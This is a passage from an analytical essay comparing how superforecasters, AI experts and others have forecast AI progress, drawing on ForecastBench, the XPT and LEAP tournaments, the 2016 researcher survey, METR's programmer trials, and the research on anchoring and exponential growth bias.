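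Nobody can score these forecasts until 2040, and a revision alone doesn't show that the earlier forecast was a mistake. AI advanced quickly during those nine months, and people should revise their forecasts when news surprises them. If superforecasters keep moving toward the experts in later waves, that would be stronger evidence of an earlier mistake, because forecasters who could have predicted their own revisions should have made them at the start. FRI will be able to check for this pattern because it plans to repeat more of its early questions from the second year onward.

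### When AI will match the superforecasters

In LEAP's fifth wave, participants forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on FRI's ForecastBench, which gives AI systems questions about future events and compares their accuracy with that of superforecasters who answered a set of questions in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes the median forecasts that FRI published in February 2026, which were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

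The superforecasters know more about this subject than most AI researchers do, so they are arguably the specialists on this question. They also knew the test's weaknesses. Some wrote that AI would win early because many of the questions are about weather, sports and financial data, which computers can look up and process easily. Others noted that developers enter so many systems that one might eventually win by luck. Good Judgment therefore objects to calling the superforecasters "bullish" on AI. The objection to the word is reasonable, but they were forecasting the result of a particular test, and a good forecast takes the test's flaws into account.

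AI has been quickly closing the gap with superforecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Software generates dataset questions from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, while market questions come from public forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events. Dataset questions suit AI better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that in spring 2026 the superforecasters still scored 0.039 on market questions and the best AI 0.059, an error about 50% larger.

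Early results have also misled people. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the test's preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions. By April, as more questions resolved, three of the four had fallen below the superforecasters.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced its latest results in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries were ahead of that median.

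FRI bases its claim of parity on tests of whether each AI system could be as accurate overall as the superforecasters. For Cassi's system the *p*-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this unfavourable to the AI would appear 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These values are too high to show that the two systems are worse than the superforecasters, but the case for parity is clearly weaker for them than for Cassi's. FRI says the results fit parity better than an AI lead. The LEAP question was when AI would beat the superforecasters, so a tie does not settle it. Still, a tie in mid-2026 makes the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 look more accurate than the experts' 2030, and much more accurate than the public's 2033.

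### The 2024 baseline

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes that there has been a tie. It points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and that AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison has to adjust for how hard each set of questions was. In a simplified example, superforecasters score 0.08 on the 2024 questions and an old AI model scores 0.12. In 2026, a new model scores 0.07 on new questions, which looks better than the superforecasters' score. But if the old model scores 0.10 on the new questions, they are probably easier by about 0.02. The superforecasters' adjusted score is then 0.06, which is still better than the new model's.

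This adjustment assumes that the new questions are easier for people by the same amount as for the old model. They may not be, especially if the new set contains more questions that suit computers. Forecasting Research Institute researchers acknowledge this problem and say that the extrapolation grows less reliable over time.

The superforecasters of 2024 also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment normally has them discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts, so an AI system that matches the median of people working separately may not match a team. But LEAP asked about the baseline set by people working separately, so this objection affects how to interpret an AI win but not the forecasts of when one would happen.

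Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction-market prices. In an earlier FRI test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the market prices it had been shown. A system that repeats market prices can score well without any judgement of its own, although superforecasters can look up prices too.

The company also cites as evidence a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a 100% chance of an interest-rate cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was below 90% for a time. The superforecasters were right, but one such event is weak evidence because the market scored almost as well. A market forecast of 92% has a Brier score of 0.0064 when the event happens, and a perfect score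 is zero.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to doubt that AI has caught up. Metaculus provides some independent support for Good Judgment's point about the baseline. It runs quarterly tournaments that compare AI systems with its own Pro Forecasters on the same new questions. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals won all four tournaments by a large margin and were still ahead of individual AI systems in May 2026. Metaculus's professionals are different people from Good Judgment's superforecasters, and the questions are short-term, so both results can be correct.

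FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, in which people and AI systems would again answer the same questions. Good Judgment wants the round to also include continuous updating and questions chosen by people who have real decisions to make. The company argues that without such changes, the baseline will become outdated again.

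## Where specialists expected too much

AI experts in the XPT and LEAP mostly expected less progress than occurred. Specialists have also expected too much from AI, but in nearly all the known cases, superforecasters did not answer the same questions, so these cases don't show that superforecasters would have done better.

### Questions both groups answered

The Forecasting Research Institute's public summary of the XPT gives separate figures for AI experts and superforecasters on four AI outcomes, and the experts were closer on all four. They were probably closer on the cost of the largest training run too. Superforecasters may have done better on some of the other measures of AI progress among the 38 resolved questions, but the summary does not break those down by group. The tournament's clear examples of over-optimistic experts are about green hydrogen and carbon capture, not AI.

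LEAP is younger, and most of its questions are still open. Where AI had already overtaken the panel's forecasts by mid-2026, as on LiveCodeBench Pro, the experts had expected too little progress. Superforecasters have a better chance of being more accurate on self-driving cars. The experts' median forecast was that these cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the superforecasters' was 8%. The share would have to grow by about 93% a year from the end of 2024 to reach the midpoint of 14%. If it grows more slowly, the superforecasters will have been closer.

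### Milestones from the 2016 survey

In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from winning at poker to writing a bestseller. Each milestone went to a random subset of the respondents, in one case only 24 people. They forecast when each task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

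Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked these forecasts in February 2023. He allowed laboratories a year to build each system, so he looked at the eight milestones for which the researchers' median date fell within five and a half years of the survey.

| Milestone | Median forecast, years after the survey | Reached by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | Yes |
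| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 4 | No |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects correctly | 4.5 | Yes |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft 2 | 5 | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 5 | No |
| Learn to sort very long lists efficiently | 5 | Yes |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 5 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.5 | No |

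Four of the eight milestones were late. That is a reasonable result, because forecasters see an even chance of a milestone happening by its median date. Levermore's rough probabilities imply that about five of the eight should have happened. Six milestones with a median forecast of ten years arrived early, as AI became able to transcribe speech, write simple Python programs, explain its moves in a game, show a filmed scene from a new angle, and answer two kinds of difficult question.

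Levermore judges that the researchers expected about nine of the 32 milestones to happen and that ten did. He gives their median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, which he calls fairly good. The score would have worsened to about 0.27 if every forecast wait had been one and a half times as long, and to 0.29 if every wait had been shorter by the same factor. The researchers as a group were therefore neither much too optimistic nor much too pessimistic.

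The score is less impressive than it seems, because a forecaster could have matched it by giving every question the same probability, as with the first Metaculus tournament. Here that probability was 31%, the share of milestones reached. Nobody knew that share in 2016, but the score alone does not show that the researchers could tell which milestones would come first. Levermore has better evidence that they could. When he shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random, the score worsened to 0.31, though he reports only one such shuffle.

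Most of the error came from expecting too little. Levermore rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%. With this rounding, the six early milestones account for 4.86 (6 × 0.81) of the total squared error of 6.80, while the four late ones account for only 1 (4 × 0.25). The rounding exaggerates the difference, because some of the 10% forecasts were originally higher. But the six early milestones would still have added about 3.4 if the researchers had given each of them 25%.

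The researchers may not have been too optimistic about some of the late milestones. Levermore counted only what laboratories had publicly achieved, whereas the researchers were forecasting what a laboratory could do if it tried. A company able to build a champion Angry Birds player might have had no reason to do so. This explanation is less convincing for laundry, since a robot that folded clothes as well as a person would be worth a lot of money.

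Other verdicts may be too generous. The Python milestone required a system to work from only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted, but language models have been trained on vast amounts of existing code. The sorting milestone also required the system to learn the method without being given the form of the solution. A strict judge could mark both as unmet, which would leave only three of the eight milestones in the table on time. The overall Brier score would still improve to 0.19, because the researchers had given the Python milestone a low probability.

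More of the survey's dates have passed since Levermore's check. With the two ways of asking the question combined, the median date was late 2024 for a robot that can assemble any LEGO set and 2027 for AI that can drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a later survey, asked respondents from 2016 about near-term milestones again, which could eventually show whether they had become more accurate.

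### Programmers who worked more slowly with AI

The best-documented overestimate is about office work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing on a large software project they had worked on for an average of five years. Random assignment decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

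| | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The machine-learning experts expected a job that takes 100 minutes without AI to take 62 minutes with it, but it took 119. The 95% confidence interval is 2% to 39% more time, and even the lower end is far from what either group of experts predicted.

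The experts did not misunderstand the setting. METR had told them how the trial worked, which software projects were involved and how many of the programmers had used AI tools before. The machine-learning experts came from leading AI companies and universities, and the economists were mainly academics and doctoral students. METR also paid for accuracy, though not much. Each expert forecast the ratio of working time without AI to working time with it, and earned

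$50 × (1 − (true ratio − forecast ratio)²), or nothing if this was negative.

A 38% saving corresponds to a ratio of 1.61, and the measured slowdown corresponds to a ratio of 0.84. An expert who predicted the 38% saving would therefore have received about $20, while one who predicted no effect would have received almost $49. The $29 difference may have been too small to motivate anyone to spend an extra hour on their forecast.

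Published evidence suggested that AI would save a lot of time. Two earlier experiments on artificial programming tasks had found that AI made people 56% and 21% faster. Both groups of experts forecast almost exactly the midpoint of these figures, 38.5%, although this may be a coincidence. In the experiment with the larger effect, programmers built a very basic web server, a task that probably appeared many times in AI models' training data. Becker and colleagues tested AI in a much harder setting, where programmers knew their projects well and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. An expert who thought carefully about these differences could have predicted a smaller saving, but few people would have predicted a slowdown.

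The programmers knew the projects best, and their forecasts were less wrong than the experts'. Yet after finishing the work, they still believed that AI had saved them time. An expert who had interviewed programmers beforehand would have heard the same thing. METR did not recruit superforecasters, but they might have made the same mistake, since they would have found the same studies and enthusiastic users.

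The trial also covers only one kind of work. Becker and colleagues warn that AI may help in other settings, and that later models could speed up even these programmers.

METR (2026) reports results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who returned from the first trial, AI now appeared to cut working time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

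METR calls this data unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI on half their jobs. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some jobs for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

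Suppose a programmer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The saving across all ten would be 30%. If she keeps the four jobs where AI helps most out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of only 10%.

METR had asked the experts about the tools of early 2025, and for those tools they got even the direction of the effect wrong. They may still have been right about where programming was heading, but too early. Their forecast of 38% is at the very edge of the interval for the returning programmers, and the bias METR describes would mean that the true figure is closer to 38% than the measured one.

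### Novices in the laboratory

A randomised trial of AI help for laboratory novices, reported in 2026, found no significant effect on its main measure. When Parry and colleagues' respondents learned the result, far more of them lowered their estimates of the risk of a human-caused epidemic than raised them. This is an indirect sign that specialists had expected the AI to help more, because people who revise their estimates consistently should lower them only if it helped less than they had expected.

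This is weaker evidence than the programmer trial. The respondents included superforecasters as well as specialists, and they were revising a forecast about epidemics rather than predicting the trial's result. A trial can also miss a real benefit if it has too few participants or if the task is so hard that almost everyone fails. Still, forecasters seem to have expected too much here, whereas they had expected too little on the written virology test.

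### Famous predictions

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals are still training radiologists, and critics often cite the prediction as proof that AI experts exaggerate. But one expert's mistake is weak evidence about experts in general. If 200 perfectly calibrated researchers each made five public predictions with 80% confidence, about 200 of their 1,000 predictions would fail, and a critic could fill a long article with those failures. Someone arguing that experts underestimate AI could write a similar article about researchers who thought the MATH benchmark was hopelessly difficult.

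A complete list of forecasts made in advance is more useful. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published forecasts for 2017 with a probability for each and later scored them himself. He gave a 70% chance each to AI playing the difficult video game Montezuma's Revenge at a superhuman level and to impressive progress in transfer learning (using skills from one task on another). He marked both as failures, but he also reported successes, including a 60% forecast of superhuman play in the game Labyrinth. Even a well-calibrated person's 70% forecasts should fail three times in ten.

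### Which kinds of forecast were too high

A popular view is that AI passes tests sooner than people expect but changes the world more slowly. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but become useful only at the rate predicted by sceptics. If he is right, specialists' overestimates should mostly be about physical tasks, workplace effects and adoption, and their underestimates mostly about benchmark scores.

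The 2016 survey covers enough different tasks for a rough check. Adding up Levermore's rounded probabilities for each kind of milestone gives the number that the researchers expected to be reached by February 2023.

| Kind of milestone | Number | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | 7 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Physical tasks for robots | 3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Language, code, images, mathematics and other | 22 | 3.4 | 9 |

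The researchers expected too much from game-playing and robots and too little from almost everything else. Levermore also judges that AI progressed faster than they expected in text generation and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The underestimate in the last row is fairly robust, because raising all that row's 10% forecasts to 20% would still give only 5.3 expected milestones.

The overestimates are less certain. If the milestones were independent and the forecasts perfectly calibrated, there would be about a 12% chance of AI reaching at most one of the seven game milestones, and about a 40% chance of it succeeding at none of the three robot tasks. The game results also don't fit the popular view, since beating a champion is a test like any other. AI companies may have lost interest in games once language models began to improve.

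A second check is a survey of forecasts for 2025, which drew 421 people, mostly through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less, so they were mostly junior specialists. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, which makes them a good group to examine for excessive optimism.

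| Measure at the end of 2025 | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, later updated to 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later updated to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
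| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were too high on one of the five benchmarks, about right on two and too low on two. The one they overestimated was SWE-bench Verified, where some reasoned that companies were working hard to raise their scores and that benchmark scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they begin to climb. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and is slightly puzzled that they led to an overestimate. The models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, so the median forecast required one model to solve more than all of them combined.

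Forecasts of public concern about AI support the view that specialists overestimate its effects on society. The forecasters expected concern to rise by about 1.6 percentage points, and it rose by about 0.2. Some of those with the highest forecasts expected job losses and safety worries to attract much more attention. This is a minor example, though, because most forecasters probably chose a small round number without much thought.

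Revenue is strong evidence against the same view. It is one of the most direct measures of adoption, and these unusually optimistic forecasters expected only about half of what the companies earned. An outdated starting value explains part of the error, but many of the forecasters also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the three companies' actual revenue rate at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion.

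Specialists' forecasts of AI's effect on work were too low for revenue and too high for time saved. METR's first trial suggests how both errors can happen. Programmers took longer with AI but believed it had made them faster, and people who believe a tool saves them time will keep paying for it. A forecaster who expects AI to spread quickly may therefore be right about sales long before measurements show any gain in productivity.

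## Do generalists anchor on the status quo?

On the XPT's three benchmark questions and its Olympiad question, superforecasters gave the actual result less than half the probability that AI experts did. A common explanation is that generalists anchor on the status quo, starting from the latest figure they know and adjusting too little for expected change. Many quantities in AI multiply by a similar factor each year, so a small adjustment soon falls far short. Generalists have forecast too low on one AI question after another, so critics conclude that anchoring explains the misses better than bad luck does.

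Daniel Kokotajlo made a version of the charge that generalists anchor on the status quo when he complained about the XPT's spending forecasts, and Jacob Steinhardt suspected that the superforecasters' first MATH forecasts showed poor intuitions. In 2023 a reader of the tournament report complained that experts in general are too conservative and fail to appreciate rapid exponential growth, so the charge is not limited to generalists.

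The tournament's organisers write, in a passage reproduced by Astral Codex Ten, that expecting technical progress to slow was not the main reason superforecasters doubted the danger from AI. The two groups' forecasts for the three benchmarks in 2030 were almost the same. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%. Correcting a bias about the speed of progress would therefore leave much of the disagreement about extinction in place, though it could still make a large difference to forecasts of costs and test scores.

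### Anchors and multiplication

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, even though the number was irrelevant to the question. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

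Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is closer to the charge that generalists anchor on the status quo when they forecast AI. People had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median estimate was 512 among those who saw the numbers in rising order and 2,250 among those who saw them in falling order. The correct answer is 40,320. They attributed these results to people multiplying the first few numbers and then adjusting too little for the rest.

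A year later, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers that grew exponentially. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Psychologists now call this underestimation exponential growth bias. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with things that grow improved the participants' answers.

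If familiarity with growth doesn't reduce the bias, as that last result suggests, an AI researcher who sees charts of rising compute every week could be just as prone to it as a generalist. The experiments also tested unaided intuition, whereas tournament forecasters have weeks to work and can use calculators. The XPT team that extended the old trend in training costs clearly knew how to calculate compound growth, even though it rejected the answer as absurd.

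Anchoring can also make a forecast too high. In METR's trial with programmers, both groups of experts predicted a time saving about midway between the results of two earlier experiments. If they started from those results and adjusted too little for the harder setting, they were anchoring too, and expected too much from AI as a result.

### A constant level or a constant rate

A forecaster who expects "no change" can mean that a quantity will stay where it is or that it will keep growing as fast as before. Suppose the cost of the largest training run rose by 91% last year, the top of the range that Epoch derived from past spending. A quantity that grows at a yearly rate *g* for *t* years becomes (1 + *g*)^*t* times as large.

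| What the forecaster expects | Multiple after one year | Multiple after three years |
|---|---|---|
| The same cost as today | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The same increase in dollars as last year | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Growth slowing to 11% a year | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Growth continuing at 91% a year | 1.9 | 7.0 |

A forecaster with exponential growth bias adds where they should multiply, which would produce something like the forecast of 2.4. The 11% in the table is the top of the range Hadshar derived from the XPT superforecasters' spending forecasts. Someone who gives that forecast may understand compounding but believe that growth is about to slow down. That belief could be badly wrong, but teaching the forecaster about exponential curves wouldn't correct it.

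The table also supports Ezra Karger's point that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its start. After one year, the forecast with 91% growth is only 1.7 times the forecast with 11% growth, but after three years it is 5.1 times as large. Questions that resolve within a year will therefore seldom show which growth rate a forecaster has in mind.

Superforecasters expected a large change from the status quo for self-driving cars, even though they looked cautious. Their median forecast was that self-driving cars would make 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. That implies growth of about 76% a year for six years, compared with about 105% for the experts' median.

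It can be unclear which status quo a forecaster is supposedly anchoring on. Astral Codex Ten estimates from the history of natural plagues that there is about a 20% chance of another catastrophic one by 2100. XPT experts gave 8% and superforecasters gave 4%, presumably because medicine has improved. The superforecasters' estimate was further from the historical rate, but also closer to saying that no such plague would happen. It could therefore be evidence either of anchoring on the present or of willingness to depart from the past.

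### How much of the change forecasters expected

If people adjust too little, their forecasts should cover only part of the change that occurs. That share is

(forecast − starting value) / (outcome − starting value)

A share of 0% means the forecaster expected no change, 100% means a perfect forecast, and anything higher means the forecaster expected too much change.

| Forecasters and question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of the change |
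|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MATH in June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 13% |
| Hypermind, MATH in June 2023 | 50.3% | 64.1% | 69.6% | 72% |
| Metaculus crowd, MATH in June 2023 | 50.3% | 74% | 69.6% | 123% |
| Hypermind, MMLU in June 2023 | 67.5% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 26% |
| Metaculus crowd, MMLU in June 2023 | 67.5% | 82% | 86.4% | 77% |
| XPT AI experts, MATH in 2024 | 50.3% | 80% | 94.8% | 67% |
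| AI Digest respondents, Cybench in 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| AI Digest respondents, SWE-bench Verified in 2025 | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| LEAP experts, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 6.7% | 14% | at least 33% | at most 28% |

Seven of the nine forecasts predicted less change than occurred, as we would expect if forecasters anchor on the status quo. But the specialists in the table also underestimated the change. LEAP's experts expected at most 28% of the change on LiveCodeBench Pro, about the same share as Hypermind's paid volunteers expected on MMLU. The table has no row for superforecasters in the strict sense. The XPT's superforecasters gave the MATH result less than half the probability that the experts did, so they probably expected a smaller share of the change than the 67% the experts expected.

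Luck affects some of these shares more than others. Hypermind's 13% on the first MATH question depends on Google having published Minerva's score on the last possible day.

Hypermind's longer forecasts are even less consistent with exponential growth bias. From 2022 to 2025 they rose by 48% to 68% a year, compounding annually. The forecasters missed because a single model made four years of the expected progress at once, a jump that someone can fail to foresee even when they extrapolate an exponential trend correctly.

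### Other explanations for the misses

Forecasters may not have known what the best systems could already do. In the first stage of the XPT, superforecasters put only a 5% chance on a MATH score above 55% in 2024. If they thought the record was still about 7%, this forecast was fairly bold, since it allowed for an eightfold increase, and their mistake was ignorance of recent progress. But if they knew that Minerva had just scored 50.3%, they were almost ruling out a five-point gain in two and a half years, which looks like anchoring. We can't tell from the forecast alone which explanation is right.

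Ignorance clearly contributed to the forecasts of training costs and virology test results, where the starting figures were out of date. It can't be the whole explanation, because LEAP shows participants the latest value where one exists, and its experts' forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro were still far too low. Showing people a current value could also create an anchor, and one entrant suspected that Hypermind's display had done so.

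Benchmark scores complicate the argument because they can't grow exponentially for long. A typical score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100%. Suppose the odds of a correct answer, which are the share of questions a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong, triple every year. A score of 10% then becomes 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% over four years, with yearly gains of 15, 25, 25 and 15 points. A forecaster who expects the first year's gain to repeat every year will underestimate the gains in the second and third years and get the fourth right.

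Flattening near 100% can therefore explain why forecasts were too low only if forecasters expected it too early. It makes anchoring harder to detect, because a forecaster who stays near the present will be nearly right about any test that AI has almost mastered. It may also explain why the XPT's two groups agreed so closely about 2030, because people with very different views of AI can all predict a score in the nineties.

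The groups disagreed much more about milestones without a scale of that kind. The XPT's version of the Turing test asks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Superforecasters expected an AI to pass it in 2060, and the experts expected this in 2045. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey took the agreement on benchmarks to mean that people disagreed about what the scores showed. Someone might expect excellent scores and still think that developers had only tuned their models for narrow tests, which is a view about AI rather than anchoring on the status quo.

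McCluskey offers another explanation in the same account, quoted by Astral Codex Ten. Someone who learned about AI from headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with human-level AI always seeming about 30 years away. He believes that by 2022 the AI industry had quickly switched from overstating its progress to understating it, which few industries do. Superforecasters who remembered the earlier disappointments were relying on a long record, as their training encourages, but that record was no longer a good guide.

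There is some evidence that low effort explains the forecasts in the early contests, since Hypermind paid little and the XPT had a long list of questions. But in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, paying people for accuracy didn't reduce anchoring. LEAP's superforecasters spend longer on each survey than its experts do but mostly give the same answers. On eight-hour tasks they gave an earlier date than the experts, which is consistent with more thought reducing anchoring, but this is a single question and the two groups differ in many other ways.

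The experts may also have been closer only because they generally expect more from AI, which makes their forecasts more accurate whenever AI advances quickly. The XPT's climate questions are consistent with this explanation. They are also evidence against a general tendency among superforecasters to anchor on the status quo, because superforecasters predicted far more carbon capture than occurred.

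High expectations can't be the full explanation either, because the experts' own AI forecasts were also too low. Nor are superforecasters simply less keen on the technology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, 69.8% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. People can expect good effects without expecting rapid ones, but this result makes it less likely that superforecasters have a general prejudice against AI.

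Tversky and Kahneman could identify anchoring because they controlled the number that people saw first. An AI tournament could similarly show a random half of its participants the latest record and the other half the record from a year earlier, both correctly dated, and then give everyone the full history. If the first group still made higher forecasts, anchoring would explain the difference. None of the contests on AI progress tested this, so the only evidence for anchoring is the size and direction of the errors, which could have several other causes.

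### When staying near the present is sensible

On most subjects, a forecast close to current conditions is a good one. Individual participants in the XPT didn't beat the no-change rule across all 38 questions. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023) found something similar when it asked a much larger group of social scientists to predict social trends, such as well-being, prejudice and political polarisation, during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. They were no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public or simple statistics such as the historical average. The more accurate scientists tended to use simple models and base their predictions on earlier data. They were also more likely to have expertise in the subject they were predicting, so the result supports both caution and specialist knowledge.

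Growth curves can also fail badly. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, the earliest from the time of Christ. On their curve, population doubles faster and faster until it becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. In *Doomsday Friday*, Pielke (2026) checked the forecast. It held up well for about three decades, implying 5.0 billion people in 1990, when the world had passed 5 billion in 1987. A forecaster who bet against the curve in 1960 would have seemed wrong for all that time. But the curve implied 26.6 billion people for 2020, and the United Nations puts today's population at about 8.3 billion. The curve failed because families began to choose to have fewer children.

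No one can be sure which part of such a curve AI is on. Training costs can't multiply forever, and the people who expected them to level off in 2022 may only have been early. But their forecasts for 2024 were still wrong, so they didn't help anyone planning for that year.

Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* reports that many superforecasters who are also specialists find it harder to notice when events undermine their detailed picture of a subject. Their confidence can mislead them more the further ahead they look. The article also describes forecasters who make the opposite mistake, rethinking everything after each headline. Staying close to the status quo until the evidence is strong protects against this overreaction.

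There is also a mathematical reason why an unbiased median forecast can sit close to the present. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a quantity will stay flat for three years and a 40% chance that it will become seven times larger. The median forecast is no change at all, because the flat outcome is more likely than not. The average forecast is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 7 = 3.4

times the present value. If the quantity then grows sevenfold, the median looks like extreme anchoring, even though the forecaster gave the outcome a 40% chance. A low median is therefore weak evidence of bias unless the forecaster also thought that high values were very unlikely.

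The XPT's superforecasters did anchor on the status quo. They gave the MATH, MMLU and Olympiad results less than a 10% chance each, and the median argument can't justify forecasts that low. They were too confident that AI would not improve quickly, although a single surge in language model progress could have caused most of their errors.

Expecting little change is a good default because most things change slowly, but it is a mistake for a quantity already known to be changing fast. Training compute had been growing rapidly for a decade by 2022, so anyone predicting a sharp slowdown needed a strong, specific reason. The XPT's teams gave reasons, such as cost-cutting and a shortage of text, that turned out to be weak. They misjudged the AI industry, and an AI specialist would have been better placed to see the error.

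### A million forecasts

If ordinary forecasters were strongly attached to the status quo, it should show in large collections of their forecasts. In October 2026 the psychologist Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and his colleagues published an analysis in the journal *PNAS* of 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, covering ten years and 12 subjects. According to the abstract of the preprint, *The knowability of the future*, the forecasts were highly calibrated despite some systematic biases.

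The study finds a bias on technology questions, but in the opposite direction from the one the anchoring argument predicts. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language report on the paper, the platforms gave too high a probability to events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low a probability to election events. In Globes' *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, an interview in Hebrew, Gilead says that security events the markets put at 75% happened only about 63% of the time. He suspects wishful thinking, because people predicted war more accurately than peace.

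NEWSru.co.il reports that the platforms were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. Later forecasts became more accurate mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen. A crowd that started from the status quo and adjusted too slowly would instead have given change too low a probability at first and raised it as the date approached. Gilead told Globes he was surprised that the forecasts were so accurate, because he had grown up on Kahneman and Tversky's work on irrationality.

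These results count against the idea that forecasters anchor on the status quo everywhere, but they provide little evidence about how superforecasters forecast AI. Most of the people on these platforms are ordinary traders and hobbyists. Gilead says that 80% of the questions were about sport and economics, which leaves about 200,000 for everything else, and technology includes much more than AI. A high probability also doesn't always mean that people expected change, because depending on how the question is worded, the event can be a change, such as a new product, or the absence of one, such as a company keeping its lead.

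A crowd can also overestimate the chance of an event while underestimating its size. For example, traders might give a 70% chance that a company will release its next model by the end of June, even though companies meet such deadlines only half the time. Those traders would be too optimistic about the date. If they also expected the model to score 60% on a benchmark, and it scored 80% when it was released in August, they would have underestimated its capabilities. The technology bias in the *PNAS* study could consist largely of missed deadlines, which would make it compatible with the low benchmark forecasts in the XPT.

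### What the 2026 revisions can tell us

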